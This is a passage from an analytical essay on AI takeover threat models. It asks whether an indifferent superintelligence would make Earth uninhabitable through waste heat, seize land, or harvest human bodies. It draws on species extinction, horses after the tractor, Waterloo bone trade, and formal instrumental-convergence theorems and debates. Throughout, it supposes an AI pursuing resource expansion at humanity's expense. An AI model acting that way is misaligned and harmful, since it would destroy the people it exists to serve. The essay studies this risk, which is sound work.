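Energy use has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year on average since 1800. At that rate, eight doublings would take nearly 300 years. Balbi and Lingam find that growth of even 1 per cent a year would end habitable conditions within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth.

Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, use a much faster rate of about 15 per cent a year, which they report is how fast AI's demand for electricity has grown over the last five years. They calculate how long waste heat would take to bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, which they call the Kelvin limit. It would take 67 years at that rate and about ten centuries at slow growth, according to a summary in *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). The blog adds that people would die long before the surface got so hot.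 On the same fast-growth assumptions, 10°C of warming would take about 38 years.

These dates are probably too early. The calculation starts with all the energy people use and assumes all of it grows at AI's rate, although AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Starting with AI's share alone would delay boiling by about 40 years. The calculation also seems to start from a temperature of about 255 K, which is what the Earth would have without greenhouse gases. Starting from today's 288 K would bring the date forward by about five years. All of this assumes that growth continues at one rate for decades. Growth could be slower, or it could be faster, since an AI that ran its own factories might double its output every year or faster.

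### Why solar panels on the ground heat less

Panels on the ground use light that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam point out that this doesn't make them entirely harmless to the climate, because panels are usually darker than the ground and absorb light that it would have reflected. If the ground reflects a share *A* of sunlight and the panels reflect a share *A*ₛ, the added heat is

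(*A* − *A*ₛ) / (1 − *A*ₛ)

of the sunlight that the panels absorb. With *A* at 0.3 and perfectly black panels, that is 30 per cent.

Suppose solar panels that reflect 10 per cent of sunlight replaced crops that reflect 20 per cent, on every field in the world. The added heat would average about 0.5 watts per square metre over the globe, enough to warm the planet by 0.4°C. Nuclear power stations producing the same electricity at 33 per cent efficiency would add six times as much heat and warm the planet by about 2.5°C.

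An AI that relied on ground panels would thus run out of land before it reached the heat limit. The simple formula gives 27°C of warming if panels that reflected nothing covered the whole planet, oceans included, and by then no light would reach any plant. Solar power collected in space and beamed to Earth would add heat as nuclear power does, because it would bring in energy that would otherwise have missed the planet.

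### Boiling the oceans

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI goes much further and boils the oceans by using them as coolant. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the chapter's technologies as speculative but call the ending their best guess at what is physically possible. On the boiling of the oceans, they refer readers to Freitas's paper on ecophagy, which is strange because the machines in that paper would probably have to keep the planet below the boiling point of water.

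The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ kg of water at an average of about 4°C. Heating a kilogram of sea water to 100°C takes about 0.38 MJ, and turning it into steam takes another 2.26 MJ:

1.4 × 10²¹ kg × 2.64 MJ/kg ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁷ J

This is about 175,000 times the chemical energy in all living things, and more than 4,000 times the energy in all fossil fuel resources. Supplying it from all the sunlight the Earth intercepts would take about 680 years, even if none of the heat escaped. An AI could therefore boil the oceans only with fusion or with energy from space. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans' deuterium holds 1.58 × 10³¹ joules, over 4,000 times what is needed, and the Sun gives off the required 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules in about ten seconds.

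The oceans could absorb a large amount of heat, but only once. Boiling water takes heat away from a machine, but the steam stays in the atmosphere and releases the heat when it condenses. The heat leaves the Earth only as radiation, unless the AI throws the steam into space, which takes at least 62 MJ per kilogram, over 20 times the energy needed to boil the water. After the oceans had absorbed what they could, the AI could shed heat only as fast as the planet can radiate it, so using them as a coolant would appeal mainly to an AI in a great hurry.

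To boil the oceans within ten years, an AI would have to release heat nearly 600,000 times as fast as people use energy now. That is about 11 doublings beyond the rate at which waste heat would warm the planet by 10°C. Boiling the oceans is physically possible, but nobody would already be able to live outside a shelter by then, so it isn't needed to explain how people would die.

### Whether growth would stay on Earth

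| Stage of growth | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all cropland | 26 | 5 |
| Freitas's limit on heat | 50 | 6 |
| 10°C of warming from waste heat | 320 | 8 |
| Use of all the sunlight the Earth intercepts | 8,600 | 13 |
| Heat to boil the oceans in ten years | 600,000 | 19 |
| Swarm around the Sun that dims the Earth by 1 per cent | 190 billion | 37 |

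The land and heat routes assume that an AI would keep expanding on Earth through five to ten doublings, but there is a good case that it would leave sooner. A solar panel in space, above the clouds and always in sunlight, produces about eight times as much electricity as the same panel on average land. A large methane rocket burns roughly 500 MJ of fuel for each kilogram it puts into orbit. A panel weighing one kilogram per square metre would generate the energy used to launch it in about three weeks, and one ten times as heavy would do so in seven months.

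Zhu and Zhu also see moving computers off the planet as a way to keep their heat away from living things. They caution that a vacuum is a good insulator, so computers in orbit would need radiators covering several square kilometres, and that the launches would heat the Earth. The launch heat looks like a minor problem, because putting a billion tonnes into orbit would release about four fifths as much heat as people now release in a year. Machines could then get further material from the Moon and asteroids, where they would have no weather, mud or oceans to deal with. Freitas likewise concluded that progress in space was the only lasting way around the heat limit.

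However, the Earth already has factories, mines and power stations. People still dig mines in Australia, even though they know that asteroids contain vast amounts of metal. An AI might find working in space much easier than people do, but it would also find it easier to dig mines and pave deserts. An indifferent AI could move into space early and keep growing on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to do both, because leaving the Earth unused would slow it down.

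Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. He still expects that an AI with no motive to spare people would kill them all, most likely as a by-product of that expansion. Some AIs might have such a motive, and after allowing for this, he estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that industrial growth would kill a large share of humanity if AIs with goals of their own took over. He calls this a guess on a very speculative topic.

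If an AI moved its industry into space early and stopped expanding on Earth, people would keep their farmland and climate for a while. But if the industry kept growing, its swarm of solar collectors would eventually block the Sun. With output doubling every year, it would take about 29 years to grow from the power that would have overheated the Earth to the power at which its collectors cut the Earth's sunlight by 1 per cent. It would enclose the Sun completely about seven years later.

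## What human economies have done with bodies and habitats

No AI has yet tried to take people's land or bodies, so the closest evidence of how a much stronger party treats weaker ones is how people have treated other species. People have hunted some species almost to extinction for meat, oil or tusks, and pushed out others by ploughing the land they lived on. Whether hunting or habitat loss does more harm depends on the species and where it lives.

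### What threatens other species

In 2016, Sean Maxwell and colleagues recorded the threats facing 8,688 species on the Red List, the international register of species and their risk of extinction. *Guns, nets and bulldozers driving species loss* (University of Queensland, 2016) reports that overexploitation, or taking plants or animals from the wild faster than they can replace themselves, affected 6,241 of these species (72 per cent). Farming affected 5,407 (62 per cent), and climate change affected only 19 per cent.

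These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many species face several threats at once. At least 2,960 must face both overexploitation and farming, and we can't tell from the count which of the two would have been enough by itself. The count also overstates the importance of harvesting because, as the environmental group NRDC notes, overexploitation includes logging, which harms birds that nest in the trees by removing their habitat. TABLE, a platform for research on food systems, adds that the study treats threats as separate when they often act together.

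Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, screened 45,162 studies and kept the 163 that compared at least two of five causes of damage: changed use of land or sea, direct exploitation, pollution, climate change and invasive species. They split each study into comparisons between pairs of causes and ranked the causes by how often one did more damage than another. This design is better because it stops a cause from ranking high just because more scientists study it.

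Changed use of land and sea ranked first overall and exploitation second, but the gap could easily be due to chance. On land, changed use ranked clearly ahead of exploitation. In the sea, exploitation ranked first and climate change second. This makes sense because farmers have to clear a field before planting it, while people use the sea largely for fishing.

Nearly 30 per cent of the comparisons went against the overall ranking. In Africa and the Americas, exploitation ranked above changed land use, though the differences between regions were not statistically significant. The evidence covers vertebrates much better than plants or insects, and it mostly concerns the period since 1970, so we can't learn much from it about earlier waves of hunting.

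Harvesting matters most for the biggest animals. Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2019) identified 362 living species of megafauna, the largest vertebrates, and found that 59 per cent of those with enough data were threatened with extinction. To their surprise, harvesting for meat or body parts was the largest single threat in every class of animal they examined, affecting 159 of the 162 threatened species for which they had information on threats. However, Reints (2019) notes in *We’re Eating the Earth’s Biggest Animals Into Extinction, Report Says* that their definition of harvesting includes animals that fishing boats catch by accident, so some of these animals die without anybody wanting their bodies.

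More recent work mostly concerns particular places. *Gain and loss* (Hemp, Miyazawa and Hurskainen, 2025) identifies land-use change, driven by rapid population growth, as the main cause of declining plant diversity on Kilimanjaro. *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?* cites estimates that people have significantly altered about 75 per cent of the land, mainly through farms, towns and roads. It also cites a finding that climate-related pressures had become dominant at sea by 2019, so the older ranking of pressures may be going out of date there.

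The two kinds of harm also make each other worse. *Circling the drain* describes rainforests in Veracruz, Mexico, where clearing left large animals with too little forest and let poachers reach those that remained. Similarly, taking people's land would make it easier for an AI to collect their bodies, even if it took the land for another reason.

Most of the living matter that people have removed, by mass, was forest, several hundred gigatonnes of carbon in all. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that fish have lost about 0.1 gigatonnes and wild mammals about 0.03. Trees make much better raw material than people do, but farmers clearing forest often burned them where they fell because the land was worth more to them than the timber.

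### When a body is worth hunting

Hunting becomes the main danger to an animal when its body holds a lot of something that people can't easily get elsewhere. A large blue whale gave about 18 tonnes of oil, which holds more energy than a thousand human bodies, and whalers could get it all from one chase. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that whaling and other hunting cut the total mass of marine mammals about fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.004 gigatonnes of carbon.

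Whaling continued long after cheap substitutes for whale oil first appeared. Kerosene replaced the oil in most lamps in the second half of the nineteenth century, but chemists later learned to harden whale oil for margarine and soap, and whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. Cheap substitutes might not protect human bodies either, because nobody can list every use that a more advanced technology might find for them.

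Poachers kill elephants for their ivory tusks, which make up only about 1 per cent of an elephant's weight, and usually leave most of the rest. NRDC gives the similar case of the totoaba, a fish that people catch for its bladder and ship around the world.

Hunting for a cheap product usually stops being profitable before the species is extinct, because hunters take longer to find each animal as it gets rarer. Hunting can continue to extinction if the price rises with rarity, as it can for ivory and rhino horn, or if hunters kill the rare animal while looking for a common one. An AI could get everything in a human body more easily from mines and air, so the value of bodies as material would not rise as people became scarce. The survivors would also be the people best at hiding. An AI that hunted people only for material would therefore probably stop before it had killed everyone, unless its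 machines made catching them almost effortless.

Meat shows another possible outcome, because people can breed the animals they want to eat. Livestock now outweigh wild land mammals by more than 30 to 1. Farmers slaughter over 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, yet chickens are in no danger of extinction. If human bodies were a valuable material that an AI couldn't get elsewhere, it might have a reason to farm people. That would be horrible, but it would differ from the extinction that the line about atoms is supposed to explain.

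Parts of human bodies can already be very valuable. Drug companies buy blood plasma because some of its proteins are hard to make in a factory, and many patients would pay a great deal for a kidney. At Waterloo, some visitors stole teeth from the dead to make dentures, according to the University of Glasgow's *New study suggests mystery still surrounds what happened to the bodies* (2022). These parts are valuable because other people need them. An economy of machines would have no patients and so no use for spare kidneys or teeth. Even the phosphorus in bodies would be easier to get from mines.

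The best candidate for a human equivalent of ivory is the information in people's brains, which Bostrom's AI scans in his account of how people might die. It is highly concentrated, and nobody could recover most of it once the brain was gone. But an AI that wanted to know how people think could learn most of that from a sample of brains, or from talking to people. It might find some information worth collecting from everyone, such as passwords or memories of particular events, but it would want this early on, while people still controlled things it needed.

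### Horses after the tractor

People kept horses mainly for their work, and their numbers fell for reasons that had little to do with the value of their bodies. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, puts the number of horses and mules on American farms at almost 26 million in 1920 and under 3.4 million by 1958. Meanwhile, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, when they outnumbered horses and mules by more than half a million, according to farm census figures cited by Southeast AgNet (2026).

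The car had less effect at first. Ford released the Model T in 1908, but according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*, the number of horses and mules kept rising until about 1920, three years after the first Ford tractor. Families could replace their carriage horses with cars, but farmers still needed animals to pull the plough.

The main problem with draft animals was the cost of feeding them. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of the tractor's effect on American farming, estimates that farm draft animals ate the output of about 22 per cent of harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920. Animals in cities and mines ate another 5 per cent. The land used to feed work animals on farms reached 79 million acres in 1915, or around three acres per animal. The animals also ate on days when they didn't work, whereas a tractor used fuel only when it ran. Csorba cites a 1943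 study in which Southern farmers saved up to half their operating costs per acre on some jobs by using a tractor instead of mules.

Farmers responded partly by breeding fewer horses. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper item from the 1920s, reports that about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. By then, 43 per cent of farm horses were at least ten years old and 11 per cent were under four. Many farmers were evidently keeping the horses they had but not replacing them.

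Slaughter for pet food and other animal feed became important later, as Csorba's figures show.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Fall since the year before | Slaughtered for animal food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 314,000 | 19,000 |
| 1946 | 11.1 million | 842,000 | 192,000 |
| 1952 | 6.2 million | 886,000 | 357,000 |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 226,000 | 107,000 |

By 1940 the number of horses and mules had already fallen by 44 per cent, yet inspected slaughterhouses took very few of them for animal food. From 1940 to 1958, they took about 3.4 million, equal to 30 per cent of the fall in numbers. The share of dying horses that went to these slaughterhouses was probably lower, because Csorba compares slaughter with the net fall in numbers, which leaves out dead horses that were replaced by foals.

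A horse's body did have some value apart from its work. In *The Vanishing "Cayuse"*, a government statistician wrote that the half-wild horses of the western range were worthless for work but had some value as chicken feed or dog biscuit. A 1933 veterinary article, in an extract published by the University of Oxford, describes three brothers who bred a heavy type of horse for meat. But the market for horse meat was far too small to replace the demand for working horses. For most owners, selling a horse for slaughter only recovered some money from an animal they had already decided not to keep.

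This is a mild form of the competition claim. If machines did all the work people now do, people would still need farmland, water and energy, and an indifferent AI would gain nothing by providing these. It might use their bodies at the end, as farmers sold old horses, but the value of their bodies would not be the reason people were unwanted.

The comparison with horses is imperfect because their owners decided whether they bred and how much they ate. People own land and grow their own food, so an AI would have to buy or seize what they live on before it could cut off their food. Replacing horses also took decades, and many lived out their working lives. An AI that moved faster might not let people do the same.

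### Bones from the battlefields

In the nineteenth century, some industries used human bodies as raw material. Farmers spread ground bone on their fields for its phosphate. From about 1811, sugar makers also filtered beet juice through bone char, made by heating bones in a kiln, to whiten the sugar. Wilkin, Schäfer and Pollard report in *The Real Fate of the Waterloo Fallen* that a Belgian politician told parliament in 1836 that a factory needed a third as much char, by weight, as the sugar it produced.

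The price of 100 kg of bones in Belgium rose from about 2 francs a few years before 1833 to 7.5 francs in 1833 and 14 francs in 1837. Belgian bone exports to France rose from nothing in 1833 to 3,000 tonnes in 1836, not counting smuggling. Most of these bones came from animals, but the battlefields of the Napoleonic Wars held tens of thousands of human skeletons in shallow graves, often beside dead horses.

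A German newspaper reported in 1821 that hundreds of people with pickaxes and sacks had dug up French soldiers outside Hamburg and sold their bones to England. The police arrested some of the diggers, but they went back to digging as soon as they got out, and the authorities gave up. Wilkin and colleagues doubt the report's figure of 15,000 graves but believe the rest. Near Leipzig, a landowner who ran a bone mill wrote that poor people brought him bones from an area where thousands of soldiers lay buried, but he carefully avoided saying whether any of the bones were human.

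The evidence from Waterloo is indirect. Between 10,000 and 20,000 men died there in 1815, but archaeologists have excavated only two human skeletons, in 2012 and 2022, and locals found about ten more around 1980. Pollard and his co-authors now think most of the bones were used to make sugar after 1833, and they found no sign of large-scale digging at the site before that year. The usual explanation had been that traders shipped the bones to Britain as fertilizer in the 1820s, which goes back to an anonymous letter in *The Times* in 1822. Pollard considered this likely in 2022, though the University of Glasgow quotes him as saying the matter wasn't quite "case closed".

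Their best evidence comes from the area around the battlefield. Officials reported illegal digging in 1834 and 1835, and in July 1835 the mayor of Braine-l'Alleud, where part of the battle took place, warned landowners that they could go to prison for it. A German geologist who visited around 1840 saw open trenches containing human and animal remains. The villagers admitted only to selling horse bones, but one workman praised the heavy bones of Napoleon's grenadiers. A French doctor who had lost a brother in the battle wrote that he had seen people digging there for bones to refine sugar.

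It seems very likely that some of the dead ended up in sugar factories, but nobody can say how many. The records of the local police and the district commissioner no longer exist, and the researchers found no report of anyone being arrested for robbing the graves. Sugar beet also needs deep ploughing, which could have destroyed many graves even if nobody sold the bones. *Bones of contention* (Wilkin and Schäfer, 2024) has since collected research on the trade in several countries.

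Wilkin and colleagues estimate that the bones of 10,000 men and 10,000 horses would have weighed 1,700 tonnes and fetched up to 238,000 francs in 1837. The estimated weight looks too high, since it works out to 170 kg of bone per man and horse, about twice the weight of their fresh skeletons. Horses would have supplied nearly nine tenths of the weight. A soldier's 10 kg skeleton would have sold for 1.40 francs, enough to buy about six kilograms of bread at 1846 prices.

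The battle was fought for other reasons, and even at record prices a skeleton was worth digging up only because the soldier was already dead, and so couldn't resist, and lay close to many others. Pollard similarly notes that the mass graves held enough bodies to be worth the effort of digging. The trade in battlefield bones died out towards the end of the century, when sugar makers found other techniques. An AI might likewise find a use for the bodies of people who had already died of hunger or heat.

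The trade also shows that disgust can give bodies little protection. Newspapers condemned it, it was illegal, and both sides claimed to honour the dead soldiers, but poor labourers kept digging while the price was good. If people will do this to their own dead, there is little reason to expect an AI with no feelings about bodies to leave them alone once they are easy to collect.

### Where the comparison with humans fails

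The human record probably makes harvesting look more likely than it would be with an AI, because people kill large animals mainly for meat, and a machine that runs on electricity doesn't need to eat. People also kill for sport. Mongabay quotes the oceanographer Paul Falkowski as saying that people have killed wild mammals "for food or pleasure". An indifferent AI would get neither from killing people, so only the material in their bodies would matter to it.

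The record of human economies may understate how likely an AI would be to harvest bodies. People use only the parts they want, such as meat, fat, hide or tusks, because they can't rebuild the rest into something else. An AI that could rearrange atoms freely would have a use for the whole body, but it would also have a use for ordinary rock.

People also care about some of the species they could destroy. They have set aside parks and agreed to stop most commercial whaling, and the number of horses in the United States has partly recovered because people enjoy riding them. An AI might have similar preferences, but an indifferent AI by definition would not.

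People also need much of what the species they displace need, including air, fresh water and moderate temperatures, so they can't change the planet very far without harming themselves. Machines would tolerate a much wider range of conditions, so an AI could destroy much more habitat than people have. Many species that have lost most of their habitat survive on land that is too steep, dry or remote to farm. A growing economy of machines might use that land too.

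## Whether an indifferent AI would forgo a very small gain

An AI that spared people would give up about 8 kg of carbon per person, energy equal to 22 seconds of sunlight from all their bodies combined, and perhaps a few weeks of industrial growth. Soares thinks an indifferent AI would refuse to give up even this little. Christiano thinks the loss is so small that almost any reason to keep people alive would be enough. They disagree more about whether an AI would be indifferent than about what an indifferent AI would do.

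### When taking a resource is worthwhile

Soares's test in *But why would the AI kill us?* is whether the benefit *b* of taking something exceeds the cost of collecting it, *c*. This leaves out anything the AI would lose by destroying what it takes. If *v* is the value to the AI of leaving the thing intact, in the same unit, then taking it is worthwhile only if

*b* − *c* > *v*

Even for an indifferent AI, *v* can be positive, because living people might still work for it, trade with it or know something it wants to learn. *v* can also be negative, if people left alive could harm the AI.

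Soares's example of cows fits this version of the rule. He writes that people haven't taken cows apart for spare parts partly because they can't yet reassemble the parts into anything more useful than a cow. He applies the same reasoning to people when he argues that they would make poor trading partners.

The condition tells us whether an AI would ever take something, but not when, because machine time is limited. If a job takes *t* hours, and each hour would earn *λ* elsewhere, the AI should do the job now only if

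*b* − *c* − *v* > *λt*

An AI with a richer source of material would therefore leave living matter until that source ran out or it had machines to spare. One commenter on Soares's post applied this to Antarctica, where collecting the little life there is might take too much work. An AI with a limited number of machines might do better to use them to take Mercury apart and build a Dyson swarm.

Limited capacity could save people, as a poor resource, from an early harvest, but it would protect them for long only if the AI grew slowly. If the AI took as much carbon from rock each year as all living things contain, the continental crust would supply it for at least 76,000 years. If it started at that rate and doubled it every year, the crust would last only 16 to 19 years, and waste heat would probably have made the planet unlivable well before then. Another commenter similarly argued that an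 AI short of machines would build more of them.

### A formal model of the argument

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts this reasoning into mathematics. The paper responds to critics such as the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave people alone.

Their model divides the universe into regions, one of which we can take to be the region where people live. Each region *i* is in some state *sᵢ*, and the agent gives that state a score *Uᵢ*(*sᵢ*). It wants the highest possible total at the end:

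*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *Uₙ*(*sₙ*)

At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Resources, such as energy, materials, machines or technology, determine which actions are possible, and actions can use them up or produce more. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score.

The paper's main idea is the "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it borrows and produces some extra. For example, building a solar panel uses energy, but the panel later generates more than was used to build it.

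Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about cheap lunches:

- Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle. Then at least one best plan takes something from the region.
- If the extra resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes something.
- This remains true if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

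In the proofs, an indifferent agent scores the human region the same whether it is a city or a crater, so that score cancels out when comparing two plans, and the agent prefers the plan that brings more resources to the other regions. The third theorem restates the condition *b* − *c* > *v*, where *v* is the most the agent could lose by changing the region.

The paper illustrates this with a toy "Bit Universe", in which every region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more than others. If it gives the human region no weight and other regions have enough 0s to turn into 1s, it burns every bit in the human region, or all but one.

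An agent that gives the region some weight still burns some of the bits there and turns the others into 1s, so at most one 0 remains. If people had wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, they would lose it either way.

### What the model assumes

The theorems assume that a "cheap lunch" exists, meaning that an AI can gain more resources by taking something than it uses up in the process. Whether this is true has to be checked by measurement. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on Freitas's figures for the energy in sunlight and living matter to support the assumption for land. These figures are good evidence that an AI would profit from taking fields and forests, but not that it would profit from taking human bodies, which could take more energy to catch than they contain.

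The theorems also show only that an agent would take something from the human region, which is less than the word "strip" suggests. An agent that put up one solar panel in the Sahara and touched nothing else would fit that result. In the Bit Universe, an agent takes nearly everything, because burning a bit requires no resources and the agent can always use the energy.

The model counts only the final state, so it can't be used to predict when an agent would take anything. An agent that harvested bodies in the thousandth year could score the same as one that did so in the first. The result also depends on the agent having idle resources, and an AI with more useful work than machines to do it would have none. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent always finds the best plan, while any real system would have to use approximations.

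The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result for indifferent agents plausible but not new. He writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. But he asks why a powerful AI would be indifferent. In the model, the weight on the human region is an input, presumably chosen by the AI's designers. If they made it large, the agent would bring resources into the region instead of taking them out.

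He also objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI might similarly find people's land useful and still not take it.

Thorstad is right that the theorems can't show that an AI would be indifferent. His claim that designers could easily give the human region a large weight is less convincing, because developers train AI systems on examples and feedback, and Soares argues that nobody knows how to specify what such a system will value. Even a large weight might not be enough. In the Bit Universe, the agent rewrites all regions, including those it values most, so people would be safe only if the agent valued their living there much as they wanted.

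### What sparing people would cost

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) gets his price for the Earth's sunlight from simple geometry. From the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius *R*, about 6.4 million metres, at a distance *d* of 150 billion metres. Its share of the Sun's light is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius *d*:

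π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / 3 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to that fortune, would be $77.18. Yudkowsky argues that an AI won't spare Earth some sunlight merely because the Sun is big, just as Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he is rich.

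For an AI that meant to spread beyond the solar system, the sunlight would be a trivial part of what it lost by sparing humans. Christiano and Greenblatt both expect delay to matter much more. If the AI had to keep the Earth livable while it built its first factories and spacecraft, it would set out later, and by then some galaxies would be out of reach.

We can estimate this loss from standard cosmology. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so even light that left the Earth today could only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. There are roughly 20 billion of them. Measured in today's distances, this limit shrinks by one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the reachable universe lost each year is about

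3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or between three and four galaxies. The next table gives the loss for several delays, with the same share of Arnault's fortune for comparison.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0000025 | 0.002 cents |
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.01 | 8 cents |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.3 | $2.58 |
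| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.6 | $31 |

Christiano's guess of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to a delay of two days to five and a half years. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says the delay would be more like a month than a year. He adds that people who share MIRI's expectation of very fast progress should expect a delay of hours or days, which would mean the AI loses even less by sparing people.

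Earth's sunlight seems like a large loss in Yudkowsky's comparison only because he measures it against the output of one star. If each reachable galaxy has 100 billion stars like the Sun, Earth's sunlight is about 2 × 10⁻³¹ of their total output. An AI would lose vastly more than that from a month's delay.

The row for 22 seconds gives a generous estimate of the value of the energy in human bodies. It assumes that burning them would bring the AI's whole expansion forward by 22 seconds, the time Earth takes to intercept the same amount of energy in sunlight. Soares makes a similar argument about the whole biosphere, saying that its energy could speed up an AI's work and so gain it extra galaxies. For human bodies, the gain would be about 250,000 stars. That is an enormous amount of matter and energy, but about one part in 8,000 trillion of what the AI could reach. Much of the dispute is about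 whether an AI would judge the gain by its absolute size or as a fraction of everything it could reach.

### The billionaire and the request for $77

Critics of the comparison point out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, by one rough count, which is over a million times $77. They add that people would be asking an AI to let them keep something they already had, rather than asking for a gift. A fairer comparison might be a man whose small company earned $77 a year until Arnault seized it and made it worth billions. If the man asked for his $77 a year so that he wouldn't starve, Arnault might well agree.

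Yudkowsky anticipates the point about charity. He writes that even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he would run out of money after fewer than three billion of them, and there are many more possible things to buy. Keeping people alive would have to be among the things an AI wanted. He says the comparison depends almost entirely on the condition "if he wanted to" rather than on the size of the fortune.

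This seems right as an answer to the people he had in mind, who say the solar system is so big that an AI would have no use for the Earth. But it doesn't show that an AI would want nothing to do with people. An AI would also be more likely to have some attitude to people than to a random item on a list of billions, since people would have built it, supplied most of its training data and dealt with it every day.

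Yudkowsky also considers whether people could trade for their sunlight. Economists have known for two centuries that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 of each, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

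But the example assumes that Sylvania survives and keeps its land. Freedonia gains an hour from trade, and might gain much more by taking over Sylvania's fields. For the AI to gain by leaving people the Earth's sunlight, they would have to use it to make something that the AI couldn't make more efficiently with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could, and compares them to horses after the car was invented.

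Some readers objected that he hadn't shown that an AI would choose force over trade, since war uses up resources and people would fight back. This objection is fair for an AI with roughly human technology, because resistance raises *c*, but much weaker for an AI that could kill everyone with almost no loss to itself.

### Slight concern or none at all

Christiano's main objection to Soares is that sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that other considerations will decide whether it does so. If it takes a billionth of those resources, even a very weak preference for people to live, or to die, will outweigh the gain from using their land and atoms. He therefore thinks any discussion of whether an AI would kill people should be about those weak preferences.

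He gives three kinds of reason why an AI might spare people. The first is that it might care about them slightly for their own sake. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most human societies would happily spend far more than that on goals such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks minds tend to form preferences messily, so an AI would probably have a few odd ones, and some might concern the civilization that built it.

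Even if an AI had no reason to trade with people, it might expect to meet aliens who care about them. It might then keep people alive, or store records of their brains, because the aliens might offer something in exchange. Some philosophers also argue for cooperating with agents one will never meet. If an agent knows that others elsewhere reason as it does, it can treat its own choice as evidence of theirs, which gives it a reason to act as it would like them to act. Christiano thinks this reasoning would be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about things that matter to other civilizations.

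His third reason is caution. An AI that had apparently defeated humanity might be in a simulation, run by somebody who wanted to see how it would treat people and would reward it for kindness. If it puts the chance of this at *p*, and the reward would be a share *r* of everything it could otherwise get, then sparing people pays if *pr* is greater than the share it gives up. For a month's delay, that share is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. With invented values of one in a million for *p* and one in 10,000 for *r*,

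*pr* = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰,

which is more than six times the price. The difficulty is that an AI could imagine tests that reward cruelty or indifference too, and it would have to decide which were more likely.

Soares replied that he had been discussing a completely indifferent AI, and added a note to the post to make this clear. He agreed that showing people would probably die also requires an argument that AI is unlikely to care about them at all. He didn't try to make that argument in the post, though he said that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

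Soares also conceded more than his post suggests. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, and plausible that it would sell records of people's brains to aliens. But he expected an AI that cared about something like humans to build an improved copy of them. People who wanted to preserve nature might remove the suffering of wild animals from it, and an AI might change people just as drastically to suit its own taste, which Soares counts as killing them.

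Shulman, a researcher who said he agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment, disagreed that this was off topic. The post is presented as an answer to people who say an AI would give up very little by sparing humanity, and when the sacrifice is that small, weak reasons can decide the outcome. An AI with no feeling for people might still see some value in trading with or studying them, or might worry about how other powerful beings would react if it killed them.

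Soares's conclusion requires *v* to be smaller than the gain. Complete indifference to people would be enough only if trade, science and caution also gave the AI no reason to spare them. Christiano's conclusion requires *v* to be larger than the gain and to apply to the actual people alive at the time, not to an improved copy. Soares could therefore be right about an indifferent AI even if Christiano is right that most AIs wouldn't be indifferent.

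### Whether an AI would act on a slight concern

Christiano's argument also depends on how an AI would weigh a slight concern against very large gains. Suppose an AI wants as many galaxies as possible, and also gives people's survival a value *k*. If *G* is the number of galaxies it gets, its score when people survive is

*U* = *G* + *k*

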